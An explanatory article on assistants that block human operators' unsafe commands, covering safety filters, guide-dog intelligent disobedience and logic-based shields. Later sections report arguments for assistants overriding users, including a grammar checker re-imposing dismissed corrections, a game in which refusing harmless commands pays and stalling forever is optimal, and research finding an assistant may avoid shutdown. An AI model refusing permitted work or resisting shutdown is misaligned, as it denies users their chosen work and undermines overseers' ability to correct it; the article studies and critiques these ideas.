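# Assistants that block or override a human operator's unsafe actions

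## Blocking an operator's action: the basic ideas

Some machines have an assistant between the human operator and the controls. When the operator (a pilot, a driver, a wheelchair user) gives a command, the assistant passes it on, changes it or refuses it, usually because the command would lead to a crash or an inescapable situation. Airliners, fighter jets and ordinary cars have such assistants. An animal can also be an assistant, as when a guide dog overrides its handler's command to cross by staying on the curb while a car goes by.

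Engineers use several overlapping terms for this subject. *Shared Control/Autonomy*, by Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, traces the term "shared control" to work on space operations at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in the early 1970s. "Shared autonomy" appeared about twenty years later, and in practice both terms now cover any arrangement in which a human and a machine jointly control one system. "Safety filter" is a narrower term for a device that monitors each command and alters it only when the command would compromise future safety. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, by Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), calls the same device "run time assurance" and describes it as working the same way whether the commands come from a person or from software.

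### States, failure and the point of no return

A system's state is all the information needed to predict what it will do next. For a car heading straight at a wall, the state is its distance from the wall and its speed. An action is what the operator or the assistant can set at each moment, such as the pressure on the brake. The dynamics are the rule that gives the next state. In *The Safety Filter*, a review of the field, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) write this rule as x′ = f(x, u, d), where x is the present state, u is the action, and d is a disturbance such as wind, motor wear, or error in the model.

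The designer then decides which states are themselves catastrophic. These states form the failure set. For the car, they are the states in which it has hit the wall. Designers specify catastrophe in different ways. They can use rules in formal logic, a score that a program learns from simulated crashes, the distance to the nearest obstacle, or an action that leaves the operator worse off whatever the goal. For an aircraft, they can use a fixed upper limit on its angle or speed, or a predicted flight path that meets the ground. For a guide dog, catastrophe is specified by the dangers its trainers have taught it to avoid.

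A system that is outside the failure set now may still be unable to avoid entering it later. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit the wall yet but will. Such a state is irrecoverable, meaning no available sequence of actions avoids the failure set from there. The safe set consists of the remaining states, from which some way of acting avoids failure forever. In Hsu and colleagues' definition, a set of states is safe if it contains no failure state and some policy (a rule that picks an action for every state) keeps the system inside the set forever.

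Finding a safe set is easy, but finding a large one is hard. A robot that never moves will never bump into anything, but some customers may not want it, as Hsu and colleagues point out. The standard numerical method for computing the largest possible safe set becomes impractical beyond about six continuous state variables, so most designers settle for a smaller set or an approximation, which they may compute from written rules or have a neural network learn.

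### A car and a wall

For example, suppose a car is traveling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a wall. It can brake at 8 m/s² and accelerate at 3 m/s², but it cannot steer. Each command lasts half a second. Braking to a stop from speed v takes v²/(2 × 8) = v²/16 meters, which is 25 m from 20 m/s. The safe set is therefore every combination of distance and speed in which the distance to the wall is at least v²/16.

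The assistant judges a command by calculating the car's position and speed when the command ends. With an acceleration a, the car travels 10 + a/8 meters in the half second and its speed becomes 20 + a/2 meters per second. The command is safe if the car can then stop within the remaining distance.

| Distance to wall | Command | Speed after 0.5 s | Distance left | Needed to stop | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
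| 38 m | accelerate | 21.5 m/s | 27.6 m | 28.9 m | no |
| 38 m | coast | 20 m/s | 28 m | 25 m | yes |
| 38 m | brake | 16 m/s | 29 m | 16 m | yes |
| 30 m | accelerate | 21.5 m/s | 19.6 m | 28.9 m | no |
| 30 m | coast | 20 m/s | 20 m | 25 m | no |
| 30 m | brake | 16 m/s | 21 m | 16 m | yes |

At 38 m from the wall, the driver can still coast safely but can no longer accelerate. At 30 m, the driver must brake to avoid a crash. At 24 m, the car is still undamaged but a crash is certain, because even with full braking it will hit the wall two seconds later at 4 m/s.

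So the assistant has to act before anything has gone wrong. It must block the accelerator when the car is still 38 m from the wall, even though the driver may intend to brake a moment later. To measure how long an intervention can wait, *The Safety Shell* (2023), a paper on automated driving, defines the last safe intervention time as the time left before the vehicle must start an emergency response if it carries on as it is. The car coasting at 38 m has 13 m of spare road, which at 20 m/s gives a last safe intervention time of 0.65 seconds.

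### Monitor, fallback and intervention

Hsu and colleagues show that very different safety filters share three parts. The monitor checks the operator's command. The fallback policy is the behavior the filter relies on to keep the system safe, which here is full braking. The rule of intervention determines what happens to a command that fails the monitor's check.

The monitor checks whether the fallback would still work after the command. Some monitors use a function computed beforehand, while others simulate the fallback when the command arrives. Either way, the guarantee follows by induction. If braking can prevent a crash now, and the monitor allows only commands after which braking can still prevent one, then braking can prevent a crash at every later moment. The monitor may never brake, because the car stays safe as long as braking would still work.

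A weaker fallback makes the filter more restrictive. Suppose the designer limits the assistant to gentle braking at 4 m/s², to spare the passengers. The stopping distance doubles to 50 m, so the filter must start forbidding coasting 60 m from the wall instead of 35 m, even though the wall and the driver are the same.

The simplest rule of intervention is a switch. At 38 m, with the driver's foot on the accelerator, a switching filter applies the full brakes. Another filter might look for the smallest change that passes the test, which here means reducing the acceleration from 3 m/s² to about 2.1. But this puts the car exactly on the edge of the safe set, where the next command can only be full braking. Control barrier functions, a popular family of filters, avoid this by limiting how quickly the system may approach the edge, so that the correction begins early and grows. This usually makes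 the safe set smaller. *Safety with Agency* (Lidard et al., 2025) argues for accepting a smaller safe set when a human is at the controls, because a switch at the last possible moment can startle operators and weaken their sense of control.

A third possibility is to blend the proposed action with the fallback's. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, observe that researchers have studied the rule of intervention much less than the other two parts. They give the fallback more weight as risk rises. Their proposed actions come from a learning program, and blending lets it keep learning during an intervention. But the average of two safe actions may not be safe. If a driver steers left round a post and the assistant steers right, the average sends the car into the post. Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety-Aware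 Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions*, make this point for robot arms in cluttered spaces and therefore apply their filter after the blending.

The rule must also cover when to hand control back. Suppose the driver at 38 m keeps pressing the accelerator. A filter that returns control as soon as the test allows will brake for half a second, let the car accelerate for half a second, and then brake again. Hobbs and colleagues call this chatter. One remedy is a latch, which keeps the fallback in control until a separate release condition is met. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) adds that a filter needs enough lead time to cover the delays in its own sensing and switching.

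### Two errors and the margin between them

An assistant can err by stepping in when the operator's action is safe (a false intervention) or by letting an unsafe action through (a missed intervention).

Suppose the road is wet and the brakes deliver 6 m/s² instead of 8. Stopping from 20 m/s now takes 33 m. A filter still set for a dry road allows the driver to coast at 38 m, starts braking at 28 m, and hits the wall at 8 m/s. The designer can prevent this missed intervention with a safety margin, such as requiring 10 m more than the calculated stopping distance after every command. The filter then blocks coasting within 45 m of the wall, and the car stops in time even in the wet. On a dry road, though, coasting is safe down to 35 m, so the filter brakes unnecessarily if the driver coasts between 45 m and 35 m.

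A wider margin makes the assistant miss fewer unsafe actions but intervene in more safe ones, and a narrower margin does the reverse. To get better at telling safe actions from unsafe ones, the assistant needs better information, such as a measurement of the road's grip, rather than a different margin.

How large the safety margin should be depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of an elevator door, where failing to detect a person in the way is serious but reopening needlessly does little harm, because there is almost always a staircase. Hsu and colleagues accept a small probability of failure for a household robot. For high-stakes systems, they see the appeal of planning for the worst disturbance within stated bounds, because statistical tests easily miss rare, extreme events.

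False interventions, in which an assistant overrides a safe action, are often more harmful than they seem. Frequent overriding can erode users' sense of agency and let their skills decay, according to *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025). The same review also warns that users who over-trust a mostly reliable system stop noticing the cases it cannot handle. An intervention can also do harm directly. For example, braking fully for a nonexistent wall is dangerous when a truck is close behind. *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (2026) cites the Boeing 737 MAX, in which faulty sensor data led to repeated unwanted interventions with catastrophic results.

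Operators may also disagree with the assistant about what is safe. *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams* (2018) starts from the theory that people supervising robots have a mental safe set and step in when a robot seems about to leave it. If that is right, an assistant will seem reckless if its safe set is larger than the operator's and a nuisance if it is smaller, even if its model of the physics is correct.

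### Recoverable by whom

The table assumes that full braking starts the instant it is called for. A machine can come close to that. An alert driver who is waiting for a signal needs about 0.7 seconds to move a foot from the accelerator to the brake, and a surprised driver may need around 1.5 seconds, though estimates vary a good deal with urgency. At 20 m/s, the car travels 14 m and 30 m during those delays. The alert driver therefore needs 39 m to stop and the surprised driver 55 m, compared with 25 m for the machine. At 38 m, the filter would still let the car coast a little longer, but even the alert driver could no longer stop in time.

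Whether a state is irrecoverable therefore depends on who would have to recover from it. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023) assigns each state the longest delay under which an agent can still stay safe from there. In a grid-world example in *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a robot can stay safe from certain squares with a delay of one or two steps, but not three. For the car at 38 m, the longest delay is the 0.65 seconds given earlier, which is ample for a computer but too short for a person.

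Fatigue affects a driver's reaction time differently depending on the hazard. In *Effects of Sleep Deprivation and Hazard Types on the Visual Search Patterns*, sleep-deprived taxi drivers reacted more slowly than rested ones overall and to covert hazards, but faster to overt ones. The National Academies' *Diagnostic Assessment and Countermeasure Selection* (2024) cites a World Road Association estimate that drivers need four to six seconds to adapt to unusual or complex demands, on top of the ordinary response time for a sudden stop. A car moving at 20 m/s travels 80 to 120 m in those extra seconds. An assistant that hands back control during an emergency may therefore leave the driver in a situation that only the assistant could have recovered from.

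Whether a system can recover depends on the actions available to it as well as its reaction speed. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) defines its "losing set" relative to those actions. For example, a car at 24 m may be able to escape by swerving even though braking alone would fail. *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding* (2021) calls a state recoverable if the robot and the human near it can stay safe by each taking a backup action, so the guarantee holds only if the human takes their backup action.

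### Advice, soft limits and hard limits

An assistant that detects danger can intervene to different degrees. It can give advice, such as a warning tone, without changing the operator's command. It can impose a soft limit, which resists the command but lets the operator override it. For example, an accelerator pedal can stiffen but still go down if the driver presses harder. Or it can impose a hard limit, which the operator cannot override.

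In the braking example, a warning leaves the driver to brake, so it must sound at least 55 m from the wall to give a surprised driver enough room. A hard limit on coasting can wait until 35 m. Many drivers would have braked between those two points without prompting, and for them the warning is a false alarm. Advice restricts the operator less than a hard limit does, but it has to come earlier, on weaker evidence. A soft limit lets an operator who insists overrule a mistaken assistant, but it also lets a mistaken operator go ahead with a fatal action.

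Control engineers also describe constraints as "soft" or "hard". In their usage, a soft constraint is a penalty that a program may trade against its other objectives, regardless of whether a person can override it.

The operator stays legally responsible even when an assistant takes some control. The UN regulation on driver control assistance systems describes assistance ranging from warnings to temporary or sustained help with steering and speed, and states that drivers "always remain responsible for vehicle control". This rule works well for advice but poorly for hard limits, because the driver is then responsible for a vehicle that has just blocked their command.

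### Safety alone, or a guess at the goal

The assistant in the braking example doesn't need to know where the driver is going. An assistant that works like this is goal-agnostic. Hsu and colleagues argue for this approach on theoretical grounds. They show that a perfect filter, one that blocks only the actions leading out of the largest safe set, lets the operator do any task as well as it can be done safely, so the designer doesn't need to know the task.

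Many assistants guess what the user is trying to do. A robot arm may infer from the first movements of a joystick which cup its user wants, then help steer toward it. Hagenow and colleagues reviewed 195 papers from 2020 to 2024, of which 22 used inference of intent or goal and 18 used filtering. Guessing correctly allows the assistant to do more than prevent accidents, but if the guess is wrong, it overrides safe commands to pursue a goal the user never had.

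Broad, Murphey and Argall (2019), in *Operation and Imitation under Safety-Aware Shared Control*, tested an assistant designed only for safety. Twenty people flew a simulated lunar lander with a main thruster to hold it up and side thrusters to turn it. The assistant used a model of the lander, learned from data, to compute at each moment the action that would best keep it upright, slow and clear of obstacles. It had no information about the destination and would have hovered without a pilot. Close to an obstacle, the assistant's action replaced the pilot's. Elsewhere, the assistant compared the pilot's command with its own and either accepted or blocked the pilot's command.

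Each person made ten attempts with the assistant and ten without it on each of three courses. An attempt succeeded if the person crossed a line safely. The assistant significantly raised the success rate on all three courses, although it gave no guidance toward the line. On the hardest course, which led through a narrow gap, the ten people who began unaided never succeeded without the assistant. The ten who practiced with the assistant first then succeeded in 18 percent of their unaided attempts. On the two easier courses, their unaided success rate was higher than the other group's by 10 and 9 percentage points, differences too small to be statistically significant with so few people.

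The assistant also slowed the pilots down. On the open course, successful flights took 27 seconds on average with the assistant and 15.5 without, and the lander crossed the line at about a third of the speed. Some of that is surely an improvement, since unaided pilots often crossed while tumbling and the experimenters counted it as a success. But Broad and colleagues' assistant falls short of the theory's perfect filter, because it penalizes speed and tilt in themselves and its danger zone is a distance that the experimenters picked by trial. It would have hindered a pilot who wanted to cross fast and at an angle and could have done so safely, so an assistant can rule out some of its operator's goals even without knowing what they are.

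## Guide dogs and the theory of justified refusal

Trainers call a guide dog's refusal of a dangerous command intelligent disobedience. *Seeing Eye Dogs*, by the American guide-dog school The Seeing Eye, explains how a blind handler and a dog share the work of crossing a street. The handler listens to the traffic and says "forward" when the cars are moving parallel to the crossing. The dog watches for cars that break the pattern, such as one turning right on red or running the light. If it sees one, it disobeys until it is safe to cross. The school also teaches its dogs to refuse a command to step off a subway platform when there is no train.

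A guide dog's handler knows the destination, while the dog, which does not need to know it, sees cars that the handler cannot. Much of the theory of justified refusal starts from this division of knowledge.

### Teaching a dog to refuse

According to the Israel Guide Dog Center's *What Is Intelligent Disobedience?* (2025), trainers begin teaching dogs to refuse unsafe commands once they can walk in harness, stop at curbs and ignore distractions. The trainers stage a hazard, such as a reversing car or a sudden drop in the sidewalk, and give a command that would lead the dog into it. They reward the dog for disobeying, then add noise, distractions and faster vehicles. Finally, the dog trains with its future handler, who has to learn not to insist when it refuses. The center describes a handler in Tel Aviv whose dog, Luna, twice refused to cross although the pedestrian light was beeping, moments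 before a motorcycle ran the red light. A single story from a charity that raises money for this training does not show how often dogs miss a vehicle or refuse a safe crossing.

Pilot Dogs' *Traffic Awareness and Safety* (2023), another school's lecture for handlers, is more guarded. It makes the handler responsible for choosing a safe moment to enter the street, and the dog responsible for avoiding any car that then threatens them. It also prescribes a drill, preferably done once on every walk. The handler waits at a quiet side road until a car is about to pass close by, then says "Forward" without the usual hand signal, because the signal might make the driver stop. If the dog stays where it is, as it should, the handler praises it gently. If it starts to move, the handler holds it back and says "No, watch!" Once the road is clear, the handler repeats the command with the hand signal.

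Some dogs learn the drill too well and begin to "stick" at curbs, in which case the school tells handlers to pause it for a few days. More practice at refusing, like a wider safety margin, should reduce missed interventions but increase false ones.

Handlers can also override a dog's refusal, and if they do so often, the dog may stop refusing. Stepping into the street while saying "Forward", or pushing the dog on with the harness, teaches it that the handler wants instant obedience, so it stops checking the traffic. Even with good handling, Pilot Dogs warns, a correct response "can never be guaranteed", because dogs do not know how dangerous vehicles are.

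### Five steps from objectives to mediation

Only about 2 percent of blind people work with a guide dog. Raising, training and placing one costs over $50,000 and takes up to two years, and the dog then works for less than ten years. In *The Seeing-Eye Robot Grand Challenge*, Mirsky and Stone (2021) give these figures as reasons to build a robot that could do the same job. They divide intelligent disobedience into five steps, using the example of a handler who says "hop up", the usual command for urging on a stalled guide dog, while a car is approaching.

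1. Global objectives: the robot has standing objectives, such as keeping the handler safe.
2. Local objectives: it works out what the handler wants now, which is usually to reach some place.
3. Plan recognition: it works out how the handler intends to get there. If there are several crossings nearby, it must tell which one the handler has in mind.
4. Consistency check: it compares the command with the global objectives and finds that moving forward would endanger the handler.
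5. Mediation: it decides what to do about the conflict. It can wait for the car to pass, lead the handler to another crossing, or set the handler's objective aside altogether.

Mirsky and Stone do not count a smart wheelchair that refuses to hit a wall as intelligently disobedient, because it does not reason about its user's goal. This criterion would exclude every safety filter that ignores the user's goal, and it may also exclude the guide dog. A dog that stays on the curb because a car is coming would do so wherever its handler was going. It needs a standing objective, a check for conflict and the simplest kind of mediation, which is to wait. An assistant needs to know the user's goal and plan only when it does something more helpful than waiting. Their companion paper, *Intelligent Disobedience and AI Rebel Agents in Assistive Robotics* (2021), gives the example of a cane that redirects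 its user when the chosen route is blocked. Nobody is in danger in this case, but the cane is more useful if it departs from the user's choice.

How much the operator loses when an assistant refuses depends heavily on what the assistant does next. *R-HTN* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) compared three kinds of simulated drone on a 20-by-20 grid. In each run, five drones headed for destinations assigned by a simulated user, with ten hazard zones scattered over the grid. In most conditions the zones also changed position at random. Obedient drones flew straight through the zones and reached two to three of the five destinations on average, because each step in a zone used up 20 of a drone's 38 starting energy points. Drones that refused to enter a zone and stopped there reached only 2 to 2.5, while drones that refused and then steered around the zone reached 4 to 4.5. Neither of these two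 kinds ever broke the rule against entering zones. The experimenters always left gaps between the zones, so there was nearly always a way around, which favored the drones that looked for one.

### The case for disobedient assistants

Mirsky (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* that an assistant that only obeys can't contribute anything its human teammate lacks, and that in some tasks the machine now has better judgment. Earlier researchers asked when a robot should reject a single command, but Mirsky wants the assistant to look further ahead. For example, a guide robot could safely take the next turn its handler asks for, yet recognize that the route leads to a crossing the handler cannot manage. It could then propose a safer route to the same destination before taking the turn.

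The paper ranks disobedience on a scale of autonomy from 0 to 5. A guide dog that refuses to cross is at level 2, and one that pulls its handler away from an obstacle is at level 3 because it briefly chooses the path. At level 4, a warehouse robot might break through its own fence to carry explosives away from a fire. Some examples are less persuasive. At level 1 the user is supposed to keep the final decision, but the example is a grammar checker that corrects a legal document after the user has dismissed the correction. The dog has good reason to overrule its handler because it can see a car that the handler can't. The grammar checker has no such advantage, and the user may have had a reason for the wording.

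Mirsky also sets limits. Researchers should start with settings where the human and the assistant share objectives, such as guide robots, and leave domains like law enforcement for later. Human designers should clearly define where the assistant may act on its own and keep ultimate control, for example over the thresholds at which a surgical robot acts by itself in an emergency. This last limit protects the designers' control rather than the operator's, so it allows an assistant that its user can never overrule.

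Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, would let users override a refusal that protects only the users themselves, but not one that protects other people, who have not agreed to the risk. The machine must give its reasons, and the user must show authority to override and accept liability for what follows. Their general rule conflicts with their example of a robot guide dog that refuses to cross in front of a car running a red light. They say the handler should have no choice, but the rule would let the handler insist, since the handler is the one in danger.

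The two answers are consistent if an override counts only when the user knows the risk. A handler who repeats "forward" has not accepted the risk of being hit, because they don't know about the car. A dog cannot tell them about it, though a robot could. A wheelchair user who can see the steep ramp ahead and wants to try it anyway has accepted the risk.

### The Intelligent Disobedience Game

*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models the guide dog's situation as a two-player Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other sees that move before responding. The handler moves first by proposing an action. If the assistant obeys, the action happens. If it disobeys, nothing changes and the handler proposes again. The game ends when the handler reaches the goal or comes to harm.

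In each state, the available actions fall into three groups: those that reach the goal, those that harm the handler, and all others. The assistant can distinguish all three. The handler can recognize actions that reach the goal but cannot tell the other two groups apart.

The handler earns +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for coming to harm. The assistant earns +1 for blocking a harmful action and −1 for blocking a harmless one. In the version meant for training learning programs, it also gets −1 for obeying a harmful command. The assistant earns nothing when the handler reaches the goal. Later rewards count as much as earlier ones.

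In the solution with one step left, the assistant blocks harmful actions and obeys the rest. If an available action reaches the goal, the handler proposes it and the assistant obeys, so the handler gets 1 and the assistant gets 0. If no available action reaches the goal, the handler gets 0 whatever they propose.

A longer game can contain what Hornig and Mirsky call a safety trap, a set of states in which no action reaches the goal and every harmless action leads to another state in the set. Once inside, the handler can never reach the goal, but the assistant can keep blocking harmful proposals and collecting rewards forever. Copilots for a simulated lunar lander can fail in a similar way, by preventing crashes in a way that also prevents landing.

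Hornig and Mirsky use induction on the number of steps to argue that optimal play avoids such traps. If the handler keeps proposing an action that reaches the goal, the assistant loses 1 each time it refuses, so it does better to obey. They conclude that the players reach the goal in finite time whenever it is reachable from the start. If it is not reachable, the game begins inside a trap and never ends.

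The model simplifies real road crossings in several ways. Hornig and Mirsky note that their environment never changes, whereas traffic does, and that a real assistant will sometimes obey a harmful command by mistake. The model also gives the handler unrealistic knowledge at the final step. It assumes that actions that reach the goal are never harmful and that the handler can recognize them. A handler whose destination is just across the road can therefore tell a safe crossing from a deadly one, which a blind handler would need the dog to do.

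### When stalling pays

The rewards have a further problem, which Hornig and Mirsky do not discuss. Suppose the handler proposes harmful actions with probability p and harmless ones with probability 1 − p. If the assistant blocks a harmless action, it loses 1 and the state stays the same, so the handler tries again. On average, p/(1 − p) harmful proposals arrive before the next harmless one, and the assistant gains 1 for blocking each of them. Blocking the harmless action therefore produces a net gain on average if p/(1 − p) is greater than 1, which is true when p is more than one half.

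For example, suppose a handler must choose among three actions that look alike to them, two of which are harmful and one of which leads to a place one step from the goal. A handler who picks at random proposes a harmful action two times out of three. If the assistant obeys the harmless proposal, the handler soon reaches the goal and the assistant earns nothing more. If it refuses, it loses 1 but can expect to gain 2 before the same choice returns. The assistant therefore does best by refusing every proposal forever, even though the goal is only two steps away. The argument that the handler can press the assistant into obeying fails here, because the handler cannot tell which action to insist on.

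Discounting later rewards only moves the threshold. If each reward is worth a fraction γ of the one before, stalling pays when p exceeds 1/(2γ), which is about 0.56 for γ = 0.9. A better remedy is to pay nothing for blocking harm and to penalize only mistakes:

| Handler's proposal | Assistant's response | Reward in the game | Reward without the incentive to stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| harmful | disobeys | +1 | 0 |
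| harmful | obeys | −1 | −H |
| harmless | disobeys | −1 | −1 |
| harmless | obeys | 0 | 0 |

Here H is the penalty for allowing a harmful action. The highest possible score is now 0, which an assistant gets by blocking every harmful action and no others. Each unnecessary refusal lowers the score by 1, however reckless the handler is. H should be large, since being run over is much worse than waiting at a curb. An assistant that is unsure whether an action is harmful should block it when the probability of harm exceeds 1/(1 + H), which is 1 percent when H = 99.

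This change removes the reward for staying in a safety trap, but it doesn't give the assistant a reason to keep the handler out of one. The assistant still gets no penalty for obeying a harmless command that leads into a trap. The designer would have to reward it for reaching the goal or penalize it for delay. Hornig and Mirsky count it as an advantage that their assistant can attend to safety without knowing the goal, but an assistant that must avoid traps needs some knowledge of where the handler is trying to go.

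The incentive to stall matters little for a careful handler, who gives few dangerous commands. It matters more for a beginner or in a cluttered place, where most commands may be unsafe.

### When inferring beats obeying

A guide dog refuses because it has seen a hazard, but an assistant might also refuse because it believes the operator has made a slip. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car, which should certainly yield to an owner who takes over because it is going too fast in the snow, but shouldn't let a child switch on manual driving by accident.

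In this model, an operator gives an order at each step and the assistant chooses whether to follow it. Every action has a list of features φ, and the operator's preferences are a list of weights θ on those features. The value of an action is the weighted sum θ·φ. The operator knows θ, while the assistant has to infer it from the orders. The operator is "noisily rational", so the probability of ordering an action is proportional to exp(value/β). The operator almost always orders the best action when β is close to zero, but the orders become nearly random when β is very large.

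Milli and colleagues compare an assistant that always obeys with one that estimates θ from all the orders so far and takes the best action under that estimate. The second assistant's autonomy advantage is the expected extra value the operator gets from it compared with simple obedience. They prove that this advantage is never negative if the assistant uses the average of θ given everything it has observed. This is because following the order is always one of the assistant's options, and it picks the option with the highest expected value. They also prove that the best assistant always obeys if and only if the operator is perfectly rational.

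Suppose a handler prefers one of two routes and names the wrong one 10 percent of the time. After nine orders for the left route and one for the right, the handler orders the right route again. If both preferences were equally likely at the start, the odds are now 9⁷ to 1, nearly five million to one, that the handler prefers the left. An obedient assistant takes the wrong route one time in ten. An assistant that infers the handler's preference from all the orders goes left, and is almost certainly right if its model of the handler is correct. If the handler has an errand on the right-hand route today, those odds are meaningless, because the model does not account for errands.

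The researchers tested the effect of wrong models in simulations with ten possible actions, ten features and β = 2. Their assistant used the maximum likelihood estimate, the value of θ under which the observed orders are most probable. With a correct model, its advantage over an assistant that always obeyed grew as it learned, and its obedience fell until it followed only the orders that were actually best. More erratic operators gained more in the end, but the assistant learned their preferences more slowly. Adding irrelevant features to the model made the assistant more obedient, and it still did better than one that always obeyed. Leaving out features that the operator cared about made it less obedient than it should have been, and could leave the operator worse off than blind obedience would have.

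Leaving out a feature the handler cares about is so damaging because it can make a sensible order look like a mistake. Suppose three routes take 5, 10 and 15 minutes and have one, two and three crossings, and the handler orders the middle one because it is shaded. If the assistant scores routes only by time and crossings, no set of weights ranks the middle route first. A handler who dislikes both would choose the shortest route, and one who enjoys both would choose the longest. The assistant therefore overrules the handler every time, even if the handler repeats the order.

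This also gives the assistant a way to detect that its model is wrong. An assistant that uses the maximum likelihood estimate and has seen only one order will follow it if any preferences in its model could make that order the best choice. Milli and colleagues therefore have the assistant obey the first ten orders while checking whether each one, taken alone, passes this test. If too many fail, it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this assistant did better than the original when features were missing and equally well when they were not. The researchers conclude that assistants should eventually decide for themselves when to obey but should "err on the side of obedience" for now.

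That conclusion fits orders about preferences better than orders about safety. Milli and colleagues treat each situation as independent of the one before, so their simulations contain no irrecoverable states. A mistake loses some value, and the next round starts afresh. Testing obedience for ten rounds therefore does little harm in the simulations, but a guide robot that obeyed its first ten orders without question might cause an irreversible accident before the eleventh.

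### Later replies

Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) objects to letting obedience depend on what the system has inferred. People need a shutdown command most when the system is malfunctioning, and the fault may lie in the model the system uses to judge the command. Carey therefore wants a small, verified module that watches for shutdown commands and can override everything else, even if the system's beliefs or objectives contain errors. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes the dispute as being over whether disobedience based on the system's own inferences is a feature or a bug.

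The theorem that an assistant should always obey a perfectly rational operator also assumes that the assistant has no information the operator lacks. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops that assumption and finds that the best assistant sometimes avoids being shut down even when the human is perfectly rational. A guide dog's refusal is a benign example. The handler's command is reasonable given what they can hear, but the dog is right to refuse because it can see a danger the handler can't hear.

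Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, give a simple example in which a person cannot correct a robot that infers their goal. The two take turns adding blocks to a structure. Two blocks are already stacked, and two remain. The person wants both at the side, but the robot initially assigns a 75 percent probability to the person wanting one at the side and one on top. The person puts a block at the side. Someone who wanted one block in each place would make that move half the time, so it only doubles the odds of the true goal, which raises its probability from 25 to 40 percent. The robot therefore puts the last block on top. If the person had started on top instead, the robot would have put the last block at the side. Either first move leads to the wrong shape, as it does whenever the robot's initial confidence in the wrong goal exceeds two thirds.

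Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose that the robot assume the person chooses moves partly to inform it. A block at the side then signals the goal of two side blocks, because a person with the other goal would have shown it by building upwards. The robot can learn the goal from a single move, whatever it believed before. They prove this for cases where every goal has a move that identifies it without putting the person at a disadvantage, and where the person chooses almost perfectly. An operator who doesn't know that the robot treats moves as signals may unintentionally signal the wrong goal.

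An assistant can also ask before it obeys or refuses. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) describes a robot that aims to increase people's ability to reach their goals. In a minimal version of the model, where the operator errs 10 percent of the time, the robot queries the operator twice before carrying out a command. Asking first suits a household robot better than a guide robot facing traffic. A car at 50 km/h covers about 14 meters each second, so the guide robot would have to stop first and ask afterwards.

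## Shields built from written safety rules

A shield is a safety filter that a program computes from written rules and a model of the system. This works when engineers can write the safety requirement as a rule, such as "the tank never overflows or runs dry". Before anyone uses the machine, the program works out which commands the shield should refuse in each state.

Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues introduced the method in *Shield Synthesis* (2015) for hardware designs too complex to verify in full. Engineers may still be able to attach a small component that enforces a few critical rules. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues adapted the idea to programs that learn by trial and error in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017).

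### Rules about time

Linear temporal logic is a notation for rules about what happens over time. It adds operators to "and", "or" and "not": G means "always", X means "at the next step", F means "eventually" and U means "until". The formula G(level < 100) requires the water level to stay below 100 liters at every step. The formula G((close ∧ X open) → XX open ∧ XXX open) requires a valve that has just opened to stay open for two more steps. If each step lasts a second, the valve stays open for at least three seconds.

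Shields enforce what logicians call safety properties, which are rules whose violation always shows up after a finite number of steps. For example, if a drone must land within ten steps of a low-battery warning, it has broken the rule if it is still flying after ten steps. "Eventually reach the destination" is not a safety property, because a late drone might still arrive. Könighofer, Alshiekh and colleagues point out in *Shield synthesis* (2017) that a shield that intervenes only when it must would put off enforcing this kind of rule forever.

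This definition doesn't involve harm, so a deadline for a routine errand counts as a safety property even if a delay would hurt nobody.

### The water tank

Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a 100-liter hot-water tank. When the inflow valve is open, between 1 and 2 liters flow in each second, and when it is closed, none does. Between 0 and 1 liter flows out each second. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. In the paper, a learning program controls the valve and tries to save energy. The calculation behind the shield would be the same if a human operator controlled the valve, because it doesn't depend on who gives the commands.

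The calculation treats the problem as a game between two players. One player sets the valve, and the other, called the environment, sets everything else, in this case the two flows. The valve player wins if the level never reaches 0 or 100 liters. Treating the environment as an opponent accounts for the worst possible flows, and a valve player who can win against those can win against any others.

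The state consists of the water level, the valve's position and the number of seconds before the valve can move again. For simplicity, the water level is in whole liters. The failure set contains every state with 0 or 100 liters. The program removes each state from which the environment can force a failure within a second, whatever the valve player does. It repeats this, treating the removed states as failures, until a round removes no more states.

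1. At 98 or 99 liters, with the valve locked open for at least another second, 2 more liters could arrive and fill the tank. At 1 liter, with the valve locked closed, the tank could run dry. The first round removes these states.
2. At 96 or 97 liters, with the valve locked open for two more seconds, the tank could reach a state that the first round removed. So could a tank at 2 liters with the valve locked closed for two more seconds. The second round removes these states.
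3. The third round finds nothing to remove, so the remaining states are the safe set.

The shield blocks any command that could lead out of the safe set. It blocks opening the valve at 94 liters, because a second later the tank could be at 96 liters with the valve locked open for two more seconds. Opening at 93 liters is still safe, because three seconds at 2 liters per second brings the level to 99. The table shows what the operator may do once the valve is free to move.

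| Valve | Level (liters) | Commands available | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| closed | 1 | open | another second closed could empty the tank |
| closed | 2–93 | open or stay closed | |
| closed | 94–99 | stay closed | three seconds open could add 6 liters |
| open | 1–3 | stay open | three seconds closed could drain 3 liters |
| open | 4–97 | close or stay open | |
| open | 98–99 | close | another second open could add 2 liters |

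The operator has a free choice at most levels. As in the braking example, the refusals come well before the failure itself.

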